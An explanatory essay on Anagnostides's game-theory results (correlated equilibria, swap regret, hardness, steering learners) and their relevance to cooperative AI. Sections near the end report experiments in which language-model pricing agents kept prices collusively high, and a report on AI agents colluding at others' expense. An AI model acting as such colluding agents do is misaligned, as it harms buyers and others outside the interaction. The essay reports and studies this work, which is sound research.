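# What Ioannis Anagnostides's game theory implies for cooperative AI and agent foundations

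## Who is Ioannis Anagnostides, and how is his work connected to cooperative AI?

Ioannis Anagnostides is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on algorithmic game theory, the study of how computers can find, learn and influence the outcomes of strategic interactions. In this field, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. Examples include firms setting prices against each other, drivers meeting at a junction, and programs trading shares. Most of his papers study what happens when players learn from repeated play, how much computation it takes to find a stable outcome, or what changes when a player can forget.

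Researchers in cooperative AI, a neighbouring field, study how AI systems that serve different people or pursue different goals can reach outcomes that are good for everyone involved. The two institutions that matter most here are the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), a Carnegie Mellon group that Vincent Conitzer leads, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research. Anagnostides has written at least four papers with members of FOCAL.

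In an undated biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, Anagnostides describes himself as a PhD student of Tuomas Sandholm and a graduate of the National Technical University of Athens, interested mostly in the intersection of machine learning and game theory. Sandholm is known for poker programs that beat top professionals. Anagnostides was still at Carnegie Mellon in 2026, when he prepared the tutorial *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (2026) with Gabriele Farina and Brian Hu Zhang, both of MIT. He has repeatedly written with Farina, Zhang, Ioannis Panageas, Emanuel Tewolde and Conitzer. Nearly all of his work is joint. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025), for example, has seven authors, including Sandholm, Conitzer, Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker.

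### Equilibrium in a game of chicken

A small game can introduce the ideas behind this work. Two drivers race towards each other, and each must either swerve or dare. The table lists driver A's payoff first, then driver B's.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. "A dares, B swerves" is one because A would drop from 7 to 6 by swerving, and B would drop from 2 to 0 by daring. By symmetry, "A swerves, B dares" is another. "Both swerve" is not, because either driver could move from 6 to 7 by daring.

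In another equilibrium, both drivers randomise, each swerving with probability p. Against such an opponent, swerving earns 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and daring earns 7p. These are equal when p = 2/3. Each driver then earns 14/3, or about 4.67, on average, and they crash one time in nine.

The game can also include a *mediator*, a third party that recommends actions to the players and, in some models, pays them. In this example, the mediator chooses "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves with probability 1/4. It privately tells each driver what to do. If both obey, each driver's expected payoff is 6 × 1/2 + 7 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5.25.

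Neither driver gains by disobeying the mediator. The mediator tells A to swerve with probability 3/4, and in two thirds of those cases B is swerving too. A then expects 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 by obeying and 7 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 14/3 by daring, so A gains nothing by disobeying. If the mediator tells A to dare, B is certain to swerve, so A gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. The same holds for B.

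Such a scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over the players' joint actions. It works as if a mediator privately recommended an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying any recommendation. The recommendations need to be private here because if A was told to swerve and could see that B was too, A would dare. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the tutorial notes, uses a traffic light as the mediator in a version of chicken with different payoffs.

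*Social welfare* is the sum of the players' payoffs. It is 9 when one driver dares, about 9.33 when both randomise independently, and 10.5 with the mediator. It would be 12 if both drivers always swerved, but no mediator can achieve that with advice alone. If the mediator recommends "both swerve" with probability above 1/2, at least one driver who hears "swerve" will be confident enough that the other will swerve, and will dare instead.

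A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker version, in which no player gains by ignoring the recommendations and always playing the same action. In chicken the two are the same, because "always dare" changes only what a driver does after hearing "swerve". They can differ when players have more actions. *Introduction* gives an example where each player has four actions, and the mediator recommends action 1 to both players half the time and action 2 to both the other half. Obeying gives each player 2. Action 3 yields 3 against an opponent's action 1 and nothing otherwise, and action 4 yields 3 against action 2 and nothing otherwise. A player who always plays 3, or always plays 4, averages 1.5. But a player who waits for the recommendation, then plays 3 on hearing "1" and 4 on hearing "2", gets 3 every time. The scheme is therefore stable only if players must decide whether to obey before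 they hear the recommendation, which in practice requires some way to bind them to that decision.

Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions for obedience are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the outcomes, so linear programming, a standard method, can find a correlated equilibrium, and even the one with the highest social welfare. Chicken has four probabilities and four obedience conditions. Nash equilibria have no such simple description, and finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems for which computer scientists believe no fast general algorithm exists. However, the number of joint outcomes multiplies with every added player, so the linear program soon becomes too large to write down.

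### Regret, and learning without a mediator

Players can reach correlated play with no mediator at all, provided they learn from experience in the right way. *Regret* is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds with the best single fixed strategy:

regret = (total payoff of the best fixed strategy against what the others did) − (total payoff earned)

A *no-regret learner* is a player whose average regret per round falls to zero as play continues. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure that compares the player's record with every rule of the form "whenever I played A, play B instead". In the four-action game, suppose two players alternate between both playing 1 and both playing 2. Each earns 2 a round, and neither regrets not sticking to a single action, since that would have earned at most 1.5. But each has swap regret of 1 per round, because replacing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4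 would have earned 3.

The frequencies of joint outcomes over many rounds can be treated as a mediator's lottery. A player's ordinary regret per round is then exactly what that player would gain by leaving the lottery for the best fixed strategy. So if every player's ordinary regret per round goes to zero, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, they approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players may randomise independently within each round, since the correlation comes from their strategies changing together over time.

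Much of Anagnostides's research builds on this result, which is weaker than it may seem. It applies to average play over the whole history, and the strategies in the latest round may be far from equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium can even assign probability to actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well, keeps ordinary regret low but can leave swap regret high. The result also doesn't guarantee that learners reach a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. For example, two learners playing chicken may settle permanently on "A dares, B swerves".

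An *extensive-form game* represents an interaction that unfolds over time as a tree of successive moves, in which players may not see everything that has happened. An *information set* is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. Chicken can be drawn this way. A moves first, then B moves without having seen A's choice, so B's two decision points (after A swerves and after A dares) form one information set. A pure strategy names an action at every information set, so a player with twenty information sets and two actions at each has over a million pure strategies. This growth makes swap regret a hard problem in such games. Forgetful players add a further complication, because their information sets can include decision points they have already passed.

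### What FOCAL set out to study

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) helped found FOCAL. In its *Announcements*, CAIF described a $500,000 grant to the lab as its first major grant and said the Center on Emerging Risk Research would give another $3 million. CAIF dates its grant to 2021–2025 and says its purpose is to understand how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems.

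Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) laid out the lab's research agenda in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. They use an example to show how even a slight misalignment can lead to the worst outcome for people, in response to the objection that aligning every AI system with human values would leave no games to worry about. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. People care about the lower number because the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is that number plus a bonus of 4 if its own quality is lower, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues down to 0 and 0, the only equilibrium. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but the result also holds on a much longer scale, where the same bonus is trivial. Conitzer and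 Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, including no-regret learning, would also end up at 0 and 0.

The agenda lists possible ways out, roughly ordered from those that suit humans to those that suit only software. The most familiar is repetition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play repeatedly and care enough about the future, it is an equilibrium for both to cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. But some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once, and repeated games can have a vast number of equilibria, including bad ones. Cooperation sustained by repetition can also be brittle. When Conitzer and a colleague modelled players who hear of defections through a social network, small changes in the parameters made the whole population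 switch from cooperating to defecting.

Before a game that will be played only once, players can disarm by taking turns removing their own options. Each removal must be verifiable before the other side makes the next. Working out whether this can succeed is computationally hard in general, but success is always possible if players can rule out particular randomised strategies. That is awkward for a person but natural for a program, because its owner can write the commitment into the code.

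The agenda also covers interactions between copies, which people don't ordinarily experience. An AI agent may well face an opponent that runs the same software. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, recommends cooperating with a copy, because the copy will probably do the same. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes, so it recommends defecting. Philosophers have argued over this since 1969, but their debate offers little guidance on how to build a learning agent that follows either theory.

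Programs might also read each other's source code. If each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but changing a single character in either program destroys it. Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Two such programs always finish running and cooperate with each other.

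Simulation raises the problem of self-locating beliefs, which are an agent's beliefs about where, when or which copy it is. Suppose player 1 can send player 2 $10, which triples on the way, and player 2 can then return as much as it likes. A selfish player 2 keeps all $30, so player 1 sends nothing. But if player 1 can simulate player 2 first, a player 2 holding $30 has to consider that it may be in the simulation, where returning money would persuade player 1 to send some. How likely it should think this is depends on unsettled questions about probability, which are connected to the choice between causal and evidential decision theory. The same questions arise for an agent whose memory has been erased.

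The last item, equilibrium selection, applies to all the others, since most of these devices create good equilibria without removing the bad ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that AI researchers have mostly tried to compute or learn an equilibrium without aiming for a particular one, and that standard learning algorithms tend to find mutual defection even when cooperative equilibria exist.

Conitzer, in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, names the price of designing agents so unlike people: researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even belief start to fail. Experiments on large language models now supply some of what intuition cannot. Tewolde (2026), in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes one that had six models play each other under different arrangements, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. With no arrangement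 in place they averaged 0.072. Repetition raised this to 0.587, a mediator to 0.695, and contracts with payments between players to 0.801, while two versions of reputation managed only 0.321 and 0.227. In theory all of these arrangements can sustain cooperation equally well, so the existence of a good equilibrium evidently says little about whether agents will find it. (The mediator in this experiment acts for the players who delegate to it. The one in a correlated equilibrium only advises.)

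### What the Cooperative AI Foundation worries about

CAIF began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's advertisement for a chief executive (2026), and its concerns are broader than FOCAL's. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the foundation, Hammond and colleagues (2025) sort failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, agents that want the same thing fail to act together, like two drivers who pick opposite sides of the road. In *conflict*, agents with different aims reach a worse outcome than necessary, as when neither driver swerves in a game of chicken. In *collusion*, agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as pricing algorithms might by keeping prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising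 dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (a group that behaves like an agent in its own right) and multi-agent security.

Collusion makes it harder to use game theory as a guide to safety. Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, so it excludes effects on anyone outside the game. If the players are sellers and the buyers are not in the model, the equilibrium with the highest welfare may be a cartel.

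The foundation's priorities in 2026 are more practical than FOCAL's founding agenda. In June it announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on large populations of agents deployed by many different actors (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The call covers realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight and control. Grants are up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and $1 million for larger ones, with decisions due in autumn 2026. The call still draws on theory, and its full text, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda among the work it builds on. A governance memo from September 2026 adds proposals for policymakers, such as standard IDs for agents, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

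### Where Anagnostides stands

Anagnostides is connected to cooperative AI through his co-authors. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Tewolde and Conitzer under both FOCAL and Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, but Anagnostides under the department alone. Tewolde and Conitzer thank CAIF, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn for funding, while Anagnostides, Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge US public funding from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and the National Institutes of Health.

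The overlap in subject matter is closer. His research on learning and on *steering*, which means using payments and advice to move learning players to a chosen equilibrium, is relevant to equilibrium selection. His research on forgetful players is relevant to self-locating beliefs, and there he and his co-authors make the link to AI themselves. Tewolde and colleagues open with testing AI agents in simulation and protecting private data, though in their impact statement they single out no particular consequence for society.

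Anagnostides does not state his views on AI risk in his biography or in any of the works named here. Where the papers do not mention AI, the implications for AI safety in the following sections are interpretations of the theorems, and he may not agree with them.

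## Can learning agents find a correlated equilibrium?

When every player has few actions, learning agents can find a correlated equilibrium without central control. How quickly they find it depends on how quickly their swap regret falls.

Learners are usually judged against an adversary, an opponent who may choose payoffs purely to make the learner do badly. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) gives the standard guarantees. After T rounds with n actions, a good algorithm can keep its total ordinary regret to about √(T log n) and its total swap regret to about √(nT). Regret per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and more if n is large. A strategic opponent can manipulate some learners that minimise only ordinary regret, but meeting the stricter standard of low swap regret protects against this.

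No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T against every adversary. Other learners are easier to face because they change their strategies gradually, so payoffs change little from one round to the next. An "optimistic" learner exploits this. Ordinary multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the action's latest loss (its payoff with the sign reversed) and η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The optimistic version replaces ℓ with 2ℓ − ℓ′, where ℓ′ is the loss from the round before. In effect, the learner predicts that the next loss will equal the latest one. If all players move in small steps, this prediction is nearly right each time, and little regret builds up.

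*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) proved that when all players learn this way, each player's total ordinary regret grows only like log⁴T, which is enough for coarse correlated equilibria. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) obtained the same growth for swap regret. With m players and n actions each, the average play after T rounds is therefore a correlated equilibrium up to an error of order m · log n · log⁴T / T. The best earlier rate was T^(−3/4).

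The extension was difficult because swap regret needs a more complicated algorithm. In a standard design, the player runs a separate learner for each action A, which chooses what to play whenever the player was about to play A. These learners produce a table of switching probabilities, and each round the player solves for the mixture of actions that the table leaves unchanged. If small changes in the table could cause large changes in that mixture, play would lose the predictability that optimism relies on, so most of the proof goes into showing that they don't.

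The fast rate requires everyone to use the same learning rule and each player to see what every action would have earned, not just the one it chose. The step size behind this rate may fail against an adversary, though an adaptive step size gives near-optimal guarantees both in that case and when everyone uses the same rule. The log⁴T factor is also large for any realistic T. With all constants set to one, it drops below √T only after about 200 billion rounds. Actual play may converge much sooner than either bound implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

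### Games with too many strategies to list

The √(nT) guarantee becomes useless when n is huge. In an extensive-form game, a player with twenty binary decisions has about a million pure strategies and would need on the order of ten billion rounds to bring its swap regret per round down to 0.01. Whether a better method could find correlated equilibria in such games has been a well-known open question since 2008.

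Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) answer this question for concave games, a broader class that includes extensive-form games, in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. In a concave game, each player chooses a point in a d-dimensional convex region, such as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and its payoff is a concave function of its own choice.

The argument rests on a new object called a fixed set. Let f be a continuous map from a region to itself. A fixed point is a point x with f(x) = x. A *fixed set* is a finite, non-empty set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the values f takes on the set. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the map f(x) = 1 − x has a single fixed point at 1/2, and {0, 1} is a fixed set because f swaps 0 and 1. Fixed sets look easier to find than fixed points, since their members need not be near a fixed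 point.

A two-player "imitation game" connects fixed sets to correlated equilibria. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −‖x − y‖²  and  u₂ = −‖y − f(x)‖².

Player 1 wants to copy y, and player 2 wants to hit f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y and y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. With a mediator, player 1 hears only its own recommendation x and may be unsure of y. Under squared distance, its best choice is the average of the values of y that could come with x, so it obeys only if x equals that average. Likewise, each recommended y must be an average of values of f(x). Each recommended x is therefore an average of values of f at recommended x's, so the recommended x's together form a fixed set. Any method that computes correlated equilibria of this game also computes fixed sets.

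The remaining step is to show that fixed sets are hard to find. The argument is simpler when the fixed set is a cycle, where the map sends each point to the next. We can replace f with a slower map that moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). This map has the same fixed points, but each step has length at most α, so a cycle of k points must be tiny. The displacements f(x) − x sum to zero around the cycle. They are also nearly equal, because f is continuous and the points are close together. Each displacement must then be nearly zero, so every point in the cycle is almost a fixed point of f. A fixed set may not be a cycle, so the full proof runs copies of the map at several speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work at all of them. At one of these speeds the linked points must be close together, and a similar argument applies. According to the paper's disclosure,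 the AI model Astra GPT-6.0 supplied this multi-speed argument, and the human authors then simplified it.

The theorem limits both the error and the *support*, the number of joint strategies to which the mediator gives positive probability. For every power C there is a power c such that finding a correlated equilibrium with error at most d^(−c) and support at most d^C is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general. This holds even with two players and quadratic payoffs. The error must be small relative to the support, because applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point produces an ε-approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points. The problem is also hard for much larger supports if the algorithm outputs an efficient program for sampling recommendations rather than a list, though the proof then uses a randomised reduction.

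Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy and linear inequalities define the strategy sets. They show hardness at exponentially fine precision, and also at polynomial precision if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but the paper states the polynomial-precision result conditionally until human experts have verified the proof.

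### A limit on learning itself

PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only under the assumption that PPAD problems have none. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound on swap regret that doesn't need this assumption and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. To guarantee swap regret per round below some inverse power of d in extensive-form games, a learner needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of d, where d is now the number of possible endings of the player's decision tree.

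In the proof's game tree, the learner picks one of k options, the environment picks one of n observations, and the learner then makes a binary choice. A plan for the binary choices is a string of n plus and minus signs, one for each observation. The adversary draws exponentially many strings at random, and almost all pairs are close to perpendicular. Each string then behaves like a separate action in a very large ordinary game, for which a strong lower bound was already known. The learner can't prepare for a string before the adversary first uses it.

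The full theorem covers any number of rounds up to exp(Ω(min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)})), where ε is the target regret and Ω hides a constant. The exponent 1/14 makes the bound weak for games of ordinary size. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is only about 15 rounds for a tree with a million endings, and about 22,000 for one with 10¹⁴.

The adversary in the proof also isn't a learner, because it fixes its sequence of payoffs without regard to what the learner does. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that independent no-regret learning can't be relied on to reach correlated equilibria in polynomial time. That is right as a statement about guarantees, but the proof doesn't show that two learners using the same rule would fail against each other in such a game. The fast rates for short action lists came from playing such learners against each other.

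### What remains feasible

Learning agents can still find an approximate correlated equilibrium. Algorithms from 2024 achieve swap regret ε in an extensive-form game after about d^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but the exponent rises from roughly 10 at ε = 0.1 to 100 at ε = 0.01.

The other option is to weaken the equilibrium so that it rules out gains from only a limited family of deviations, called Φ. If Φ contains every function from recommendations to strategies, the result is a correlated equilibrium. If it contains only constant functions, the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Linear deviations, for which efficient algorithms exist, fall between these two, as do families that a polynomial number of features can describe, such as low-degree polynomials. The 2025 paper on the "frontier of tractability", by Brian Hu Zhang, Anagnostides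 and five co-authors, handled these richer families when payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the learning result to concave payoffs, with a number of rounds polynomial in the dimension and in 1/ε.

A short calculation explains why restricting deviations helps. Suppose a player wants a randomised strategy from which one particular deviation φ brings no gain. It can start at any strategy x₀, apply φ repeatedly to get x₁, x₂ and so on, and choose uniformly among the first M strategies. With payoffs u between 0 and 1, the average gain from φ is

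(1/M) · [u(x₁) − u(x₀) + u(x₂) − u(x₁) + … + u(x_M) − u(x_(M−1))] = [u(x_M) − u(x₀)] / M ≤ 1/M.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the player never has to find a fixed point of φ. But with general concave payoffs and exponentially small error, computing even these weaker equilibria is at least as hard as finding fixed points of contractions (maps that bring points closer together), a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. If payoffs are quadratic and the number of players is fixed, the equilibria are easy to compute even at this precision.

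A mediator can also make the problem easier by revealing less in advance. In a *normal-form* correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives each player a complete plan before play begins, whereas in an *extensive-form* correlated equilibrium, it reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches that decision. Polynomial-time algorithms for finding an extensive-form correlated equilibrium have existed since 2008.

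*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show what goes wrong when players see the whole plan at the start. Player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or continue to a game in which both players want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones. Each player gets 2 if both choose that player's favourite, 1 if both choose the other concert, and 0 if they choose differently. If a fair coin decides the concert, player 1 gets 3/2 on average by continuing, which is more than 5/4. But if player 1 already sees in its plan that the coin chose the concert it likes less, it expects only 1 and stops. A mediator could use the fair coin if it waited until player 1 had continued before naming the concert.

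The solution is to require that, at each state, a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. Knowing the plan in advance then gives a player no reason to avoid a state. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, trying values of these constant payoffs on a fine grid and solving a linear program for each. It applies to Markov games, in which all players observe the current state, and takes time of order S(AH/ε)^(O(n)) for S states, A actions, H stages, n players and error ε. This is fast for two or three players but impractical for fifty. If the mediator must draw its recommendations independently across states, the problem is PPAD-hard when the number of players can grow, or when there are three players and the error must be exponentially small. The algorithm also computes the equilibrium centrally, with full knowledge of the game, so it doesn't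 show that agents would reach one by learning.

### What is still open

The PPAD-hardness theorems for concave games don't cover extensive-form games, the case that prompted the question. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026), Cheval, Horn and colleagues showed that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium in these games is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD, for any number of players with perfect recall. They start from a very accurate approximation to a Nash equilibrium and treat it as a mediator's lottery over joint plans. They then reduce the lottery to at most 1 + N(N − 1) joint plans, where N is the number of endings in the game, without changing what any player would gain from any deviation. Finally, a linear program adjusts the probabilities to make the equilibrium exact. They used the AI model GPT Astra 6.2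 to explore and derive these results.

They also prove a matching hardness result, but only when the support must stay within a specified limit. For two players, one such limit is (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1), where d₁ and d₂ count each player's free choices. If each player has twenty binary decisions, this limit is 441 joint plans. The proof doesn't cover other polynomial limits or the case with no limit.

Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a normal-form correlated equilibrium with unrestricted support in an extensive-form game. Even for two players, it is open whether an algorithm can find an ε-approximate one in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. The lower bound on swap regret rules out finding one this efficiently through worst-case regret guarantees, but other methods might work. Finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is a harder problem. *On the Complexity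 of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is PSPACE-hard when the number of players can grow.

### From the theorems to AI agents

There is little about AI in the complexity papers. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* uses the example of a traffic coordinator that gives autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before they depart, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* mentions algorithmic collusion among the uses of swap regret. Any further connection to AI has to be inferred, and that inference faces two obstacles.

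Hardness theorems concern the worst case. The imitation game is hard because someone can choose f to be hard, and a negotiation between two software agents may contain nothing like it. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) studies very large games with a hidden structure and finds that learners can reach correlated equilibria in them efficiently. Whether real interactions between AI agents have such structure is an empirical question.

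The convergence theorems also assume that each agent's regret per round falls to zero, which language models don't reliably achieve. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues tested them in online learning and repeated games and found cases where total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret per round doesn't fall. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes off-the-shelf models as struggling to minimise regret, and proposes training them directly on swap regret.

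How agents see the past strongly affects how they play. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 language-model agents choose routes through a congested road network for 40 rounds. They presented the history in eight ways, varying whether agents saw a full transcript or a summary, payoffs or regrets, and everyone's choices or only their own. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents saw summaries, regrets and only their own choices.

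Pricing experiments from October 2026 point to the same conclusion and give the clearest test of swap regret. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. In any correlated equilibrium of this game, each seller earns at most the margin from one step on the price grid. They first tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, running each pairing ten times for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings that didn't involve an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. When UCB played itself, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

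Language-model agents that set one price per period after reading the raw history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they played each other. Those that periodically issued a probability distribution over prices, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices instead.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that play has no swap regret exactly when its overall frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, so the high-price agents must have had lasting swap regret. Their ordinary regret could still have been low. For any target price, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a coarse correlated equilibrium of a pricing game in which both sellers always charge more than that price.

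This swap regret is not evidence of incompetence, because regret is calculated with the other players' moves held fixed. Bichler and colleagues observe that a language model may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects the rival to respond with lower prices later. The forgone profit adds to the model's regret, even though both sellers end up richer. The same happens with cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, so two agents that keep cooperating must have high swap regret. Training agents to minimise swap regret would therefore work against cartels, but it would also remove cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation.

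*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) assumes, instead of vanishing regret, that agents update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule and learn to respond optimally to those beliefs. Under this assumption, their play eventually follows a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The paper tests this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing copies of itself in five games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma. Equilibria of a repeated game can include both sustained cooperation and permanent defection, so agents that meet the assumption may settle on either.

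## Can learning agents be brought to an outcome that is good for all of them?

An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 1. A lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 1/2. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag and another for both to hunt hare, and each hunter prefers the first. But if each begins by hunting stag less than half the time, hare earns more on average, so both learn to hunt hare and keep hunting it.

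Anagnostides and his co-authors proved that learners have no efficient way to reach the best equilibrium. They also showed that a mediator can lead learners to an equilibrium of its choice with payments that shrink towards zero.

### Why learners have no shortcut

Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, asked how many rounds two learners need to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest social welfare. The players randomise independently in each round, so their average play over T rounds is a mixture of T independent pairs of strategies, which limits what they can achieve.

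When T = 1, the mixture is a single independent pair, so the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds it. When T reaches n, the number of actions each player has, the limit no longer excludes any joint distribution, because every one can be written as a mixture of n independent pairs. In each pair, player A plays one fixed action and player B randomises as the distribution requires for that action.

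Linear programming can then find the best coarse correlated equilibrium directly. If the two players have 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 200 conditions. If the solution must be a mixture of only a few independent pairs, the program has to multiply the two players' probabilities, so it is no longer linear and linear programming can't solve it.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a near-best equilibrium that is a mixture of n^(1−ε) independent pairs. This holds even if the players know the whole game in advance and coordinate fully, so the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of information.

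The proof builds a game from a network. Each of the two players names a node, and each earns 1/2 if the nodes are linked or identical, plus a tiny bonus if they are identical. A player can instead guess the other's node, and a correct guess transfers k/2 from the other player to the guesser. A player who names any one node much more often than one time in k would therefore lose payoff to correct guesses. To reach high welfare, the players have to spread their choices over about k nodes that are all linked to each other. Such a set is called a clique, and finding even a rough approximation to the largest clique is NP-hard.

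Playing several rounds makes the search easier, but only by a limited amount. The players can split a clique of k nodes into T groups and use one group per round, so they match and collect the bonus more often. Each group is a clique of k/T nodes. An algorithm for the best T-round play would therefore find a clique within a factor of 2T of the largest. Approximating the largest clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, so T has to be close to n before the problem can become easy.

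Similar results hold for maximising one player's payoff or the payoff of whoever is worse off, and for approximations to any fixed ratio. One version of the game always has an equilibrium that gives both players almost nothing. If the network contains a large clique, the game also has an equilibrium that gives each player at least 1/2. Players can't efficiently tell whether this better equilibrium exists.

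These results are limited because n rounds is not many. In a game with 100 actions, the players could try all their actions in 100 rounds, and each would then know its full payoff table. The main theorem also applies only to very small errors, which shrink as a power of n. If the permitted error stays fixed as the game grows, Anagnostides and colleagues rule out only a constant number of rounds, and that result relies on an unproved conjecture about cliques hidden in random networks. The theorem therefore rules out a fast route to a good outcome, but it doesn't explain why learners who play for much longer still end up in bad equilibria. For example, the two hare hunters have only two actions each, yet more rounds won't help them.

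### How a mediator can steer learners

A mediator that knows the game can compute a good equilibrium, but it still has to lead the learners to it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) calls this the steering problem. Its ten authors, including Anagnostides and Conitzer, first presented the work in 2024.

The mediator watches the game and can pay the players but not fine them. It assumes only that each player's regret, with the payments included, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. As play continues, the average payment per round must fall to zero, and the outcomes must become indistinguishable from those of the target equilibrium. Without the requirement on payments, the problem would be trivial, since a mediator with unlimited money could buy any behaviour.

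In the stag hunt, suppose the mediator pays anyone who hunts stag a small bonus α, plus 1/2 if the partner chose hare. Each hunter's payoffs are then:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1 + α | 1/2 + α |
| **Hunt hare** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hunting stag now earns at least α more than hunting hare, whatever the partner does. Each time a hunter chooses hare, their regret compared with always hunting stag therefore grows by at least α. If their total regret is at most √T, they can choose hare at most √T/α times.

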